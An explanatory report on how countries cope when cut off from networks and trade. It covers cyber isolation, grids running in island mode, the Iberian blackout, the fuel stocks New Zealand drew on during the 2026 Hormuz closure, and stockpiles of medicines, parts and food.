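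On 14 June 2026, less than three weeks after Iran reconnected, a cyberattack disrupted four of its banks. It hit communications equipment that the banks shared, according to The News International's *Four Iranian banks hit by cyberattack, prompting major service disruptions* (2026). The timing is equally consistent with three explanations: the shutdown had held the attackers off, they had been inside all along, or they found unpatched systems when the gateway reopened. In each case, the banks were still vulnerable after nearly three months of isolation.

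Iran was a poor test of isolation as a cyber defence, because its government had other priorities. A shutdown designed for defence would let in carefully checked patches and threat warnings and make as few other exceptions as possible. Iran's officials and favoured commentators kept their access, and each of those connections was a possible way in for attackers. Iran had earlier shut down the internet during protests in 2019 and 2022, when there was no war. Radio Farda's *فریدام هاوس* (2026) reports that Freedom House, an American group that rates civil liberties, lowered Iran's internet freedom score in 2026 from 13 to 9 out of 100, placing it among the most repressive countries, along with China and Myanmar. Any government that builds a system to disconnect its people for their safety can also use it to silence them, and so can later governments.

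### Isolating a power station's controls

Many of these objections are weaker for small networks. An air gap is a complete physical separation between a sensitive network and all others. Armed forces use air gaps for classified systems, and some nuclear power stations use them for their controls. Microsoft, which has a commercial interest in keeping its customers connected, accepts that air gaps make sense in such cases, where a break-in could be disastrous, but argues against extending them to government in general. Each separate network needs its own servers and maintenance, and staff who find it inconvenient may start using private email instead.

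The best-known attack across an air gap is Stuxnet, a worm discovered in 2010. It sabotaged uranium centrifuges at Natanz in Iran, whose control systems were not connected to the internet. The worm travelled on USB drives, and someone carried it in, perhaps unknowingly. It changed the speed of the centrifuges while showing operators normal readings, and probably wrecked about 1,000 of them. It needed no commands from outside. The air gap made the attack much harder, since the attackers needed detailed knowledge of the plant and several previously unknown flaws in Windows. Most governments and nearly all criminals could not have managed it at the time.

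A country is harder to isolate than a power station, where only a few hundred people might bring in a USB drive and managers can ban the drives or check each one. A country has tens of millions of people with phones and laptops. Disconnecting also disrupts a country far more, because a modern economy needs the internet constantly, while a turbine's controls rarely do. A power station can stay disconnected for years without making anyone's card payments fail. Its engineers have to carry patches in by hand, but they can get them from offices that remain online.

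## Running a national electricity grid alone

A power station with isolated controls still shares a grid with every station it is wired to, and in most of Europe that grid crosses dozens of borders. A country can disconnect from this grid in seconds by opening the switches on its cross-border lines. It is then in island mode, with no synchronised connection to its neighbours, and must keep its own grid stable without them.

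### What a grid must do every second

Grids store very little electricity, so power stations must produce almost exactly what customers are using at every moment. The frequency of the current shows whether supply matches demand. In continental Europe, the generators in conventional power stations all turn in step, and the current alternates 50 times a second (50 Hz). If one station fails, the others have to carry its load, so they slow down and the frequency falls. If it falls too far, more generators disconnect to avoid damage, which makes the shortage worse.

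Inertia slows the fall in the grid's frequency. Generators weigh several tonnes and lose speed only gradually, but wind and solar plants don't naturally provide this effect, according to RTE's *Foire aux questions* (2026), an explainer from the French grid operator. Within seconds, power stations and batteries raise their output, using spare capacity they have held back, known as reserves. If that isn't enough, automatic switches cut off some customers so that the rest keep their power, which is called load shedding. After a total collapse, the operator needs power stations that can start without outside electricity, known as a black start. Most can't, because their pumps and controls run on grid power.

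A small grid has much less time to react. When a power station fails, the frequency at first falls at a rate of

$$\frac{f_0\,\Delta P}{2HS}$$

Here $f_0$ is the normal frequency, $\Delta P$ is the lost power and $S$ is the capacity of all the generators running. $H$ is the number of seconds for which the energy stored in the spinning machines could supply their full output. *Baltic System Operators Conduct Planned Frequency Stability Tests*, published by the Latvian grid operator AST, says that Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania were using about 3,600 megawatts (MW) in total when they ran in island mode in February 2025. If $S$ is 3,600 MW, $H$ is 4 seconds and a station producing 400 MW fails, the frequency falls by 0.69 Hz a second. On a continental grid with 300,000 MW running, the same failure makes it fall by 0.008 Hz a second.

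European grids start load shedding at about 49 Hz. If no reserves responded, the small grid would fall to that frequency in a second and a half and the continental one in two minutes. American reporting thresholds also differ by grid. A sudden loss of generation triggers an emergency report at 2,000 MW in the country's two largest grids but at 1,400 MW in Texas, according to Secure the Grid's *OE-417 Electric Emergency and Disturbance Report* (2021).

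### The Baltic states' day alone

The grids of the three Baltic states had been part of a system run from Moscow since Soviet times. They disconnected from it on 8 February 2025 and joined the continental European grid through Poland the next day. OSW's *Baltic de-risking* (2025) puts the cost of the project at €1.6 billion, including work in Poland, with the European Union paying 75%. The three countries installed synchronous compensators, heavy spinning machines that supply inertia without generating power. Lithuania also had 200 MW of batteries, according to Energy-Storage.news' *Battery storage helps Baltics disconnect from Russia’s BRELL grid*.

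During the day in between, the operators switched generators on and off to see how the frequency responded. A unit at Lithuania's Elektrėnai power station also dropped out unexpectedly. Supply stayed stable, according to AST's *Frequency stability tests in the Baltic countries have been successful*.

The test lasted only a day, nearly all of the region's power stations were running, and the three countries were not completely cut off. They generated about 300 MW less than they used. The difference probably came from Finland or Sweden through direct-current (DC) cables, which carry power between grids without tying their frequencies together.

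The Baltic states could have stayed in island mode, but it would have been expensive. *Integration of the Baltic States into the EU electricity system* (Purvins, Huang and colleagues, 2017) compared the investment in reserves and power lines that each option would need. It also considered a large nuclear power station that Lithuania was then thinking of building.

| Option | Investment, € million | With the nuclear station |
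|---|---|---|
| Stay on the Russian-run grid | 28 | 43 |
| Island mode, own reserves only | 264 | 816 |
| Island mode, sharing reserves over DC cables | 103 | 103 |
| Join the Nordic grid | 602 | 974 |
| Join the continental grid, existing line | 18 | 18 |
| Join the continental grid, with a second line | 215 | 209 |

An isolated grid needs enough reserve capacity to replace its largest power station immediately, so one very large station makes isolation much more expensive. On the continental grid, other countries provide most of those reserves. Purvins and colleagues found that in island mode the Baltic states would usually have been short of reserves even with most of their fossil-fuel stations running. The table leaves out many costs, as the final bill of €1.6 billion shows, so its ranking is more reliable than its prices.

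The switch also left Kaliningrad, a Russian exclave between Lithuania and Poland, permanently in island mode. Russia had built four gas-fired power stations there that can meet all of the exclave's demand. In 2024, however, their gas still came mainly by pipeline through Lithuania, and the ship meant to provide a backup supply by sea was often away carrying exports.

### Isolated grids in a storm and a war

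Texas runs a separate grid with only weak links to its neighbours. In February 2021 a severe cold spell disabled power stations across the state. For more than two days an average of 34,000 MW of generation was out of action, nearly half of the grid's record winter demand, according to *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas* (2021) from FERC, the federal energy regulator. The grid operator ordered power cuts of 20,000 MW to prevent a total collapse. FERC's *Final report February 2021 freeze underscores winterization recommendations* says that more than 4.5 million people lost power, some for up to four days. More than 200 people died, and some estimates reach 700, according to American City & County's *Federal report highlights Texas grid failures*.

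The cold caused the shortage, but the Texas grid's isolation made it worse. Federal investigators concluded that the blackouts would have been less severe if Texas could have imported more power, according to Community Impact's *Federal report finds more work is need to prevent power outages* (2021). Links carrying another 5,000 MW would have prevented a quarter of the power cuts. Texas might not have received that much, though, because other southern and midwestern states were short of power in the same storm.

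Ukraine ran its electricity grid alone, in "island mode", for nearly three weeks in 2022, though it had planned to do so for only three days. Its grid operator, Ukrenergo, disconnected from Russia and Belarus on 24 February for a test due to end on the 27th, according to CMS's *Ukrainian energy system joins unified European electricity system ENTSO-E*. Russia invaded the day the test began. Ukrenergo completed the test, decided not to reconnect to Russia, and asked for an emergency connection to the European grid, which it got on 16 March.

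Europe could connect Ukraine that quickly because the work had begun in 2017 and was due to finish in 2023, as Swissgrid's *Emergency synchronisation of the power systems in Ukraine and Moldova* (2022) notes. Ukraine had already invested more than €700 million, according to iclub.energy's *Ukrainian power system is fully synchronised with the European power network ENTSO-E*.

Ukraine's experience is stronger evidence than the Baltic test that a country can run its own grid, since it lasted longer and took place during an invasion. But isolation also made the grid safer for Russia to attack. IEEE Spectrum's *How Russia Sent Ukraine Racing Into the “Energy Eurozone”* explains that Russian forces no longer had to worry that a blackout they caused in Ukraine would spread into Russia.

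### The Iberian blackout

On 28 April 2025 mainland Spain and Portugal lost their entire electricity supply in about half a minute. The official inquiry found that the problem began with voltage, which is roughly the pressure that pushes current through the wires. Frequency is normally the same across a whole grid, but voltage varies from place to place, so operators have to control it locally. If the voltage gets too high, generators disconnect to avoid damage.

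The *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) from ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, identifies several causes. Spain allowed up to 435 kilovolts on its main lines, close to the level at which generators disconnect, while Portugal's limit was 420. Many Spanish wind and solar plants did not adjust to changes in voltage, and some conventional stations provided less voltage control than the rules required. Spain also had shunt reactors, which lower voltage, but staff switched them by hand. About 58% of their capacity was connected when the crisis began, and there was no time to connect the rest.

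At 12:32:57 a transformer near Granada disconnected, cutting off 355 MW of wind and solar power. Larger losses followed within 20 seconds. The plants that dropped out had been helping to hold the voltage down, so each loss pushed it higher and caused more plants to disconnect. Load shedding, which is designed for a shortage of power, started automatically but couldn't stop the collapse. It may even have raised the voltage further, because voltage rises on lightly loaded lines.

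The panel found that Spain would have lost synchronism with the rest of Europe even with much more inertia, according to UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout*. Some commentators had blamed the blackout on a lack of inertia because Spain was getting most of its power from wind and sun. Spain's grid operator, Red Eléctrica, mainly blamed the power companies, and maintained in *The SO presents its report* (2025) that its own shunt reactors had worked correctly. The panel's criticism of switching them by hand spreads the blame more widely.

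The links between countries contributed to the failure. In the half hour before the collapse, power began to swing back and forth between Iberia and the rest of the continent. French and Spanish operators calmed the swings partly by reducing the flow across their border, which also raised the voltage in Spain. Portugal suffered much more from being connected. None of its generators had disconnected before Spain's grid could no longer be saved, but it was importing about a third of its power from Spain and lost power too. France avoided a national blackout because automatic switches cut the lines at the border, though some customers in the French Basque Country lost power for less than 20 minutes.

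The same links then helped Spain restart. According to ENTSO-E (2025), a line from France was live again about ten minutes after the collapse, and one from Morocco followed at 13:04. France sent 500 MW at first and 2,000 MW by the evening. Morocco supplied up to 100 MW, according to The North Africa Post's *From Blackout to Green Cables*. Even 2,000 MW was only about 8% of the demand Spain had lost, but it gave the operator a stable frequency to which it could reconnect power stations and customers in stages. Several Spanish hydroelectric plants also restarted without power from the grid (a "black start").

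Portugal had no such help, because its only neighbour was also without power. Its two black-start plants started only at 16:11 and 17:26, after earlier attempts failed. A line from Spain came back at 18:36 and sped up the rest of the restoration. Portugal still finished first, in 12 hours compared with Spain's 16 according to Digital Substation, probably because its grid was much smaller.

Red Eléctrica called the French link crucial to the recovery and wants more capacity. But Damian Cortinas, who chairs ENTSO-E's board, said that twice the capacity would not have prevented the blackout or sped up the recovery (Insurance Journal, 2025). Both could be right. Spain needed some outside power to start the recovery quickly, but its progress after that may have depended more on how fast staff could safely reconnect the grid.

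### Imported equipment

A country that can run its own grid may still depend on foreign factories to repair it. The hardest parts to replace are large transformers, which raise the voltage for long-distance lines and lower it again near customers. American buyers waited months for one in 2020 but two to four years by 2024, according to *Addressing the Critical Shortage of Power Transformers to Ensure Reliability* (2024) by NIAC, a government advisory council. Data centres and new power stations are competing for the same factory slots, and pv magazine USA (2026) still reported waits of up to four years in May. Transformer prices have risen by about 75% since 2019, adjusted for inflation, according to the IEA's *Rising component prices and supply chain pressures*.

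A country needs more spare transformers when replacements take longer to arrive. Suppose it has 200 large transformers and two fail in an average year. If a replacement takes 50 weeks, which was typical in 2021, four spares give it a 95% chance of covering every failure during the wait. Wood Mackenzie's *Mind the gap* puts the average wait in mid-2025 at 128 weeks, which raises the number of spares needed to nine. This calculation assumes that failures are independent, but an attack could destroy nine transformers in one night. It also assumes that any spare fits anywhere, although many large transformers are built for one particular site.

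Solar panels and batteries depend on inverters, which turn their direct current into the alternating current the grid uses. Many inverters are connected to the internet so that their makers can monitor and update them. The IEA warns that attackers could break in through these connections, or that a manufacturer could build in a back door or send out malicious code in an update. Chinese companies made more than 200,000 MW of the inverter capacity on Europe's grid, according to Reuters.

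In *Toolbox to restrict risky photovoltaic (PV) inverters from European electricity grid*, Groothuis (2025) argued that Chinese inverter suppliers could shut down Europe's grid, since Spain's collapsed after losing 2,200 MW. Groothuis, a member of the European Parliament, wrote this before the inquiry had explained how much poor voltage control contributed to the collapse. A well-run grid of that size should survive such a loss. *Is EU solar energy at risk from a Chinese cyber threat?* (DW, 2026) reports that experts consider a Europe-wide blackout unlikely but think someone could use the inverters to disrupt particular regions. A small isolated grid would be easier to disrupt. In the Baltic example, an attacker who switched off 400 MW of solar power would cause as sudden a shortage as the failure of the power station.

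In 2026 the European Commission restricted EU funding for projects that use inverters from high-risk suppliers, but this doesn't affect equipment already in use. Lithuania has gone further and blocked Chinese suppliers' remote access to control systems. This closes the most obvious route for an attack, though someone then has to install updates another way.

### Preparing a grid to run alone

Many of the measures that protect a grid against a cyberattack also help after a storm. Staff need to be able to run substations by hand if the control system fails. In December 2015 hackers cut off power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine, and engineers restored it within hours by going to the substations and closing the switches by hand. But manual operation is only a fallback, and Spain's hand-switched reactors were far too slow for a collapse that took half a minute.

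Operators can also divide their control networks into segments, so that someone who breaks into one office or solar farm can't reach the rest. It may be worth putting a full air gap around the most sensitive controls. Black-start plants need regular tests under realistic conditions, along with phones and radios that work without the grid. Portugal had the plants it needed but lost several hours getting them to start.

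Staying connected exposes a country to its neighbours' failures. Portugal lost power this way in 2025, as did parts of France in 2006 because of a fault in Germany. But permanent isolation would give up shared reserves every day to avoid rare failures. A country can reduce the risk more cheaply by staying connected, fitting switches that cut the links automatically in an emergency, and practising island mode so that it can keep running until the links are safe to use again. DC cables are another compromise, since they carry power and some reserves without spreading every frequency disturbance.

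Links help less in a catastrophe that hits every country at once, because a link is useful only if the neighbour has power to spare. France and Morocco could help Spain restart its grid because their own were still running. If those had been down too, Spain would have depended entirely on its own black-start plants, and then on its fuel stocks.

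## Stockpiles and supply chains when imports stop

A country that can run its grid alone still needs fuel for its power stations, trucks and tractors, and most countries import much of it. A country with 25 days of cover, or 25 times its normal daily use, runs out in 25 days if imports stop completely and everyone carries on as before. More often some imports keep arriving and people use less, so the stock lasts

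$$T=\frac{S}{d-m}$$

days. $S$ is the days of cover, $d$ is the share of normal use that continues, and $m$ is the imports that still arrive, as a share of normal use. If $m$ is at least as large as $d$, the stock never runs out.

| Imports still arriving | Use, compared with normal | How long 25 days of cover lasts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 25 days |
| None | 35% | 71 days |
| 50% | 100% | 50 days |
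| 90% | 100% | 250 days |
| 90% | 93.5% | Nearly two years |

A modest stock can cover a small shortfall for a long time or a large one briefly, but it can't replace imports permanently. If imports stop for good, a country needs another supply, such as its own oil wells, or a way to do without them, such as vehicles that run on domestically generated electricity.

### New Zealand when the strait closed

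The Strait of Hormuz normally carries about 20 million barrels of oil and fuel a day out of the Persian Gulf, roughly a fifth of what the world uses. Iran closed it within days of the American and Israeli attack of 28 February 2026.

New Zealand stopped refining oil when its only refinery, Marsden Point, closed in March 2022. Singapore and South Korea supplied 70% of the country's fuel in 2023, according to *Fuel Security Study* (Twomey, Heuser and colleagues, 2025), and South Korea was getting 71% of its crude oil from the Gulf. The figures below come from *Impact of the Middle East conflict on our fuel security* (2026) and *Fuel stock and shipping updates* (2026), two pages by MBIE, the ministry responsible for energy.

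| Days of cover | Petrol | Diesel | Jet fuel |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the country, 1 March | 27 | 25 | 28 |
| At sea, 1 March | 22 | 29 | 22 |
| Legal minimum | 28 | 21 | 24 |
| In the country, 8 November | 29.5 | 25.7 | 32.7 |
| At sea, 8 November | 28.7 | 26.7 | 25.1 |

New Zealand's fuel totals for 1 March were 49 days of petrol and 54 of diesel, but more than half of the diesel was still on ships. An economist told RNZ that the fuel onshore would last about a month at most if supply stopped completely, even with rationing (RNZ's *How much fuel does NZ have* (2026)). Importers may also count fuel at sea towards the legal minimum if the ship is heading for a New Zealand port and is within 200 nautical miles of the coast, according to *Fuel Framework* (2026), an analysis by the New Zealand law firm Buddle Findlay.

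A small difference in counting caused a scare in March. MBIE left out fuel on ships that were unloading, and commentators predicted a severe diesel shortage by Easter. The corrected figures for 22 March, reported in Newstalk ZB's *All eyes on diesel as Govt set to release latest fuel stocks*, put the country's diesel at 18.1 days onshore and another 11.6 on ships already in its ports.

Twomey and colleagues also considered what would happen if no fuel arrived for 90 days. Stocks would meet 31% of normal petrol use and 27% of normal diesel use. Even in the strictest COVID-19 lockdown, diesel use was still 30–40% of normal, more than the stock could supply for 90 days. Emergency services, utilities and the armed forces need only about 5% of normal diesel use, and at that rate a stock that normally lasts 25 days would last more than a year. But the 5% seems to leave out most of the trucks and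 farm machinery that keep shops supplied.

Keeping the Marsden Point refinery would have helped less than it might seem, because it ran mainly on imported crude, which the closure of the strait also made scarce. New Zealand's own oil could meet only about 15% of its needs, according to Buddle Findlay. Reopening the refinery could take six years and cost NZ$4.9–7.3 billion, according to Argus' *Reopening New Zealand refinery could cost $4bn* (2025). Twomey and colleagues found better value in storing more diesel, buying more fuel trucks and switching faster to electric vehicles. Of these, only electric vehicles permanently reduce the need for imported fuel, but they will replace diesel trucks more slowly than petrol cars.

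### When a cargo doesn't arrive

In April the government asked the consultancy Envisory what would happen if suppliers began to cancel shipments. Twomey and West (2026) write in *Fuel Supply Disruption* that an importer learns of a cancellation at least a day before the ship is due to load, or about 20 days before the fuel is due in New Zealand. Finding another cargo and a ship takes two to four weeks. Loading and sailing then take 19 days from the usual Asian ports, 27 from India or 32 from the United States. Asian refineries were short of crude, so Twomey and West expected replacements to come from India or the United States, arriving 25 to 35 days later than the original cargo.

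About ten ships carrying diesel reach New Zealand in a normal month, so during those 25 to 35 days the country would be short only of the missing ship's cargo.

| Cargoes lost | Diesel lost | Chance in any month | Effect on national stocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ship with mixed fuels | About 2 days' use | 12% | A little lower than usual |
| One large diesel cargo | About 4 days' use | 9% | Down to about the legal minimum |
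| Two large cargoes within 20 days | About 9 days' use | 1% | As low as 16 days |

Importers usually hold about four days of diesel above the 21-day minimum, so one large cancelled shipment would use up that margin. After two such cancellations, the government would have to let companies go below the minimum. Twomey and West thought customers would probably still get their fuel, because the low point would last only 10 to 15 days.

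The probabilities are guesses based on an assumed 25% chance each month that a supplier cancels a cargo, compared with about one cancellation every two years in normal times. No supplier had cancelled a cargo by mid-April. The 1% for two large cargoes looks like 9% multiplied by 9%, which would be right only if cancellations were independent. A South Korean ban on fuel exports could stop several ships in the same week.

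MBIE's *Options for mitigating fuel shortages* (2026), a briefing to ministers dated 14 March, had already included a scenario closer to that, in which New Zealand loses half of its Asian supply and finds no replacement in Asia. Fuel already at sea would keep arriving for 24 days, but new cargoes from further away would take 52. Half the supply would be missing for the 28 days in between, a shortfall equal to 14 days' use. Stocks could cover most of this if companies went below the legal minimum, but diesel stocks would fall from 25 days' use to about 11. The scenario also assumes that somebody further away is willing to sell.

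### What a higher price does

By April the price of diesel had doubled for a typical New Zealand customer. Twomey and West expected this to cut demand by only 6–7%. Hauliers and farmers can't switch fuels within weeks, and many would rather pay more than leave a truck or tractor idle.

If demand responds in the same proportion to each further rise, the price needed for any given cut follows from

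$$\frac{Q}{Q_0}=\left(\frac{P}{P_0}\right)^{-0.1}$$

where $Q$ is the amount people use, $P$ is the price, and the zeros mark the values before the crisis. To cut demand by 15%, which is the loss of one large cargo in a month, the price would have to rise about fivefold. For a 30% cut it would have to rise more than thirtyfold. Nobody should trust the formula that far from anything economists have measured, but it does show why Twomey and West doubted that price alone could close even the smaller gaps.

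A high price also helps a rich country by attracting cargoes. Asian diesel is normally cheaper than American or European diesel, but in March it became much more expensive, which gave American refineries a reason to send fuel across the Pacific. MBIE therefore advised ministers against cutting fuel tax for everyone and preferred direct help for households and essential services that could not cope. It also warned that strict rationing could backfire if it came too early, because ships were still on their way and a sudden drop in fuel use might leave them no empty tanks to unload into.

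### From March to November

MBIE's *Fuel plan to protect economy amid disruption* (2026) announced a four-phase plan on 27 March. New Zealand began in the first phase, which involves no compulsory rationing, and was still in that phase in May. After some panic buying in March, people and businesses used less fuel than usual, according to MBIE's *Fuel supply disruption response* (2026). Scoop's *Updated Fuel Stock Data Is Available On The MBIE Website* reports that total diesel cover, including fuel at sea, fell to 41.3 days on 22 April. By 8 November cover was 52.5 days, almost exactly its starting level, and importers had orders in place for the next three months.

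The government also created a diesel reserve by spending NZ$21.6 million to refurbish two old tanks at Marsden Point, which the fuel company Z Energy filled with roughly 90 million litres. Z Energy owns the fuel, but the government decides when to release it. The first shipment arrived on 24 June, according to MBIE's *Opening of government diesel storage tanks* (2026), nearly four months after the strait closed. The contract was due to end in December, but in October ministers extended it to 1 August 2027 (New Zealand Government's *Diesel reserve extended to maintain fuel security* (2026)). They describe the reserve as about nine days' use, but at MBIE's figure of 10.7 million litres a day, it would last slightly more than eight.

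New Zealand could have had something similar before the war. The industry group Energy Resources Aotearoa reports that, to save money, the government dropped an earlier plan for a seven-day reserve of 70 million litres, which would have cost about NZ$84 million. A rule requiring major importers to hold more diesel takes effect only in July 2028, according to MBIE's *Fuel security plan released* (2025).

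A public reserve can also lead importers to keep smaller stocks of their own, because they expect the government to rescue them. The country may then gain little. Twomey and West therefore recommended releasing the reserve only as a loan, and only after more than one cargo had been lost. The importer would take the diesel on the day its own cargo was due, then refill the tanks when the replacement cargo arrived.

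Other countries' stocks helped too. The members of the International Energy Agency (IEA), a group of mostly wealthy oil importers, agreed on 11 March to release 400 million barrels, according to the IEA's *Oil Market Report* (2026) for that month. That equals 20 days of the strait's normal oil traffic. New Zealand meets part of its own IEA obligation with "tickets", which are contracts for oil held in Britain, Japan or the United States. Releasing that oil eases the world market but doesn't add to the fuel stored in New Zealand.

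The strait had not fully reopened by November. An interim deal between the United States and Iran in June collapsed in July. *Gulf Oil Exports Recover as Hormuz Shipping Struggles* (Schuler, 2026) reports ship traffic about 65% below normal and seven attacks on tankers in the latest weekly count. But crude exports from the Gulf had recovered to 82% of their pre-war level. Part of the recovery probably came from pipelines that avoid the strait and from transfers between ships off Oman and the United Arab Emirates, which *Hormuz reopening to release wave of oil supply, depress prices* (Verma, Liu and Lee, 2026) had described in June. Exports of refined fuels were still only about half their normal level, and diesel in Europe cost 77% more than before the war. IEA members planned to release another 71 million barrels by the end of February 2027.

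### Who went short

New Zealand got through mainly because it could pay for fuel. Twomey and colleagues had predicted this in 2025, reasoning that a small, wealthy country can outbid others for the little fuel it needs. Australia's government went further by taking on some of the financial risk for importers. This had secured about 400 million litres of diesel by 24 April, according to MBIE's *Meeting with Hon Chris Bowen on fuel* (2026).

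But when global oil supply falls, a smaller cut in one country means larger cuts elsewhere. Twomey and West thought the closure might eventually remove about 10% of global supply. If New Zealand cut its use by only 6–7%, other countries would have to cut theirs by more than 10% on average. MBIE told ministers in March that a long closure would very probably cause shortages and rationing in many emerging countries in Asia and Africa.

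The Philippines, which imports most of its oil from the Middle East, had an energy crisis from late March to the end of June. Diesel there rose above 140 pesos (more than US$2) a litre, around a fifth of the country's daily economic output per person of about US$11. In New Zealand, the same price would have been less than a fiftieth of daily output per person. Drivers in Vietnam were already panic buying in the second week of March.

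Wealth protects a country only while others are willing and able to sell to it. An exporting government that fears shortages at home may ban exports whatever buyers offer, and a severe pandemic could leave refineries and ships without crews. If imports had stopped, New Zealand would have had only its 25 days of diesel and whatever ships already at sea delivered.

### Switzerland's compulsory stocks

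Switzerland has prepared for that kind of emergency since before the Second World War. It has no coast, and much of its fuel comes up the Rhine. Swiss law requires importers to hold about four and a half months of petrol, diesel and heating oil, three months of jet fuel, and several months of staple foods and important medicines. The importers own the goods and sell the oldest first, so the stock stays fresh. A levy on imports pays for storage, and the system costs residents roughly 10 to 15 francs each a year. The government has had to open the stocks for fairly ordinary problems, such as low water on the Rhine in 2018.

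New Zealand could afford something similar. Raising its diesel stocks from 25 days' supply to 135 would take about 1.2 billion litres. At the price in the abandoned plan, that would cost NZ$1.4 billion, or about NZ$270 per resident. The country could recover most of this money by selling the fuel later. At 5% interest, holding the fuel would cost about NZ$13 per resident a year, plus the cost of tanks.

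Whether the larger stock is worth its interest cost depends on what it is for. Twomey and colleagues estimated that losing half of the country's fuel supply would cost 0.72% of GDP, or about NZ$2 billion. If the larger stock prevented all of that loss, it would cover its interest cost as long as such a disruption happened at least once every 29 years or so. But part of the loss comes from the world price, which a stock in New Zealand doesn't lower, and a few extra weeks of diesel would cover the 14 days' shortfall in MBIE's scenario. The rest of a Swiss-sized stock would matter only in a much longer or more complete cut-off, but it would then be extremely valuable. At the lockdown rate of use in the first table, 135 days of cover would last just over a year.

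### Medicines

Diesel is fairly easy to stockpile because one litre is much like another. Medicines are harder because a health service uses thousands of them, and a large stock of one doesn't help a patient who needs another.

Medicines also expire. If pharmacists use the oldest packs first, each pack in a ten-month stock waits ten months, so a drug that keeps for 24 months reaches patients with 14 months left. In a three-year stock, the same drug would expire before anyone used it. Finland requires manufacturers, importers and hospitals to hold between three and ten months of normal use, depending on the medicine. That is long enough for a factory to reopen or for regulators to approve another supplier, but far too short to build a pharmaceutical industry, especially since many countries that make their own pills import the active ingredients from China or India.

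Supplies that people rarely need in normal times, such as masks for a pandemic, are harder to keep fresh because little of the stock gets used and replaced. Finland opened its emergency mask stocks in March 2020 and was soon buying more abroad, but one large shipment was unsuitable for hospitals. Taiwan expanded its own mask production within months, but masks are much simpler to make than antibiotics.

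A few medical supplies can't be stockpiled. Doctors use technetium-99m, a radioactive tracer, in millions of heart and cancer scans a year. It comes from molybdenum-99, which only a handful of reactors produce in quantity. Half of any supply of molybdenum-99 decays every 66 hours, so about 3% is left after two weeks. When the main reactors in Canada and the Netherlands were both out of service in 2010, hospitals around the world had to postpone scans or use other methods.

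Even a country with its own factories can run short of essential goods. In September 2024, Hurricane Helene flooded a plant in North Carolina that made about 60% of the intravenous fluids used in American hospitals. Hospitals rationed fluids and postponed operations, and the manufacturer flew in supplies from its plants abroad. A country cut off from trade could not have imported those supplies.

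### Spare parts and chips

A country stockpiling spare parts can't know which parts will break. Suppose it depends on 1,000 kinds of essential part, and one of each kind fails in an average year. With three spares of each, any particular kind has a 98% chance of lasting through a year without imports, so about 20 of the 1,000 kinds would still run out. To have a 95% chance that none runs out, the country needs seven spares of each kind, or 7,000 parts to cover about 1,000 failures. Stockpiling on this scale is especially expensive for parts like large transformers, which cost millions each and fit only one site.

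People can get around some shortages by stripping machines for parts. After Western sanctions cut off aircraft parts in 2022, Russian airlines stripped some of their Airbus and Boeing jets to keep others flying. They were still flying Airbus and Boeing jets years later, but they also bought parts through other countries, so their supply was never completely cut off. Stripping planes also shrinks the fleet. An airline that grounds a tenth of its remaining planes each year for parts has about 59% of its original fleet left after five years.

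Computer chips are hard to replace but slow to wear out. After the 2011 earthquake in Japan, Toyota asked its suppliers to hold between two and six months of chips. When a global shortage began around the end of 2020, other carmakers closed assembly lines while Toyota kept building cars. The shortage outlasted Toyota's stock, and the company had to cut its planned production for September 2021 by about 40%.

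If a country lost its chip imports, the first effects would be in its factories and in the price of new equipment. The phones, servers and control systems already in use would keep working for years. If they last six years on average and their ages are evenly spread, about a sixth would need replacing in the first year, and repairs and rationing could make the rest last longer. Few countries could use that time to begin making advanced chips. The Dutch company ASML builds all the machines that print the finest patterns on chips, using parts from suppliers in many countries. Chip factories also need helium, some of which comes from Qatar through the Strait of Hormuz, and liquid helium slowly boils away in storage.

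## Feeding a country without trade

People need food every day, whereas a country can keep its old computers running for years without imports. Some countries grow several times as much food as they eat, and others grow almost none. Even a large food exporter may harvest much less once trade stops, because its farmers use imported diesel, fertiliser and machine parts.

### Measuring self-sufficiency

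For food, statisticians usually take a country's need to be whatever it uses, so the self-sufficiency ratio is

$$\frac{P}{P+M-X}\times 100\%$$

where $P$ is production, $M$ is imports and $X$ is exports. A country that grows eight million tonnes of wheat, imports three million and exports one million has a ratio of 80%. But a country may use more or less than its people need. If a poor country runs out of money and stops importing food, its ratio rises to 100% while its people go hungry.

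Whether a country can feed itself also depends on whether one counts calories or particular foods. New Zealand produces 9,569 kilocalories (kcal) per person per day, according to Boyd and Wilson, and a person needs roughly 2,200 to avoid losing weight. That is enough calories to feed about four times its population. But McDowell, Smith and colleagues (2026) found in *The Cost of Self‐Sufficiency* that the country grows fewer legumes, nuts and seeds than it eats. Foods not grown there commercially, such as rice, bananas and sugar, make up 16% of what New Zealanders eat by weight.

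*Gap between national food production and food-based dietary guidance* (Stehl, Vonderschmidt and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest comparison by food group. It takes each country's food production in 2020, subtracts animal feed, seed, losses, waste and non-food uses, and compares the rest with the Livewell diet, which the conservation charity WWF designed to be healthy and sustainable. The diet is adjusted for the age of each population.

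| Food group | Countries that produce enough |
|---|---|
| Meat | 65% |
| Fruit | 47% |
| Legumes, nuts and seeds | 46% |
| Starchy staples | 45% |
| Dairy | 44% |
| Fish and seafood | 25% |
| Vegetables | 24% |

Of 186 countries, only Guyana produced enough of all seven food groups. China and Vietnam produced enough of six. Afghanistan, Iraq, Macao, Qatar, the United Arab Emirates and Yemen did not produce enough of any. Under a different recommended diet with more legumes and nuts, no country produced enough of more than five.

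A country that fails this test would not necessarily starve, since people can live for a long time without enough fish or vegetables. The results also don't show what a country could grow if it had to, because cheap imports discourage farmers from growing some foods. But the method counts a chicken as home-grown even if it ate imported soybeans, and wheat even if the fertiliser came from abroad. For a country cut off from trade, losing imported feed and fertiliser could matter more than a shortage of fish.

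### Farming without imported inputs

Farmers need diesel for tractors and harvesters, and dairy companies need it for the tankers that collect milk. Factories make most nitrogen fertiliser from natural gas. Australia imports about 2.4 million tonnes of urea, a nitrogen fertiliser, each year, nearly all of it from the Gulf (Jayasuriya, *Global oil chokepoint shows up fragile fuel security*, March 2026). The closure of the Strait of Hormuz therefore threatened Australian farmers' fertiliser and diesel at the same time. Many farmers also buy new seed every year, because the offspring of hybrid maize and many hybrid vegetables yield poorly. Milking machines have rubber parts that wear out within months.

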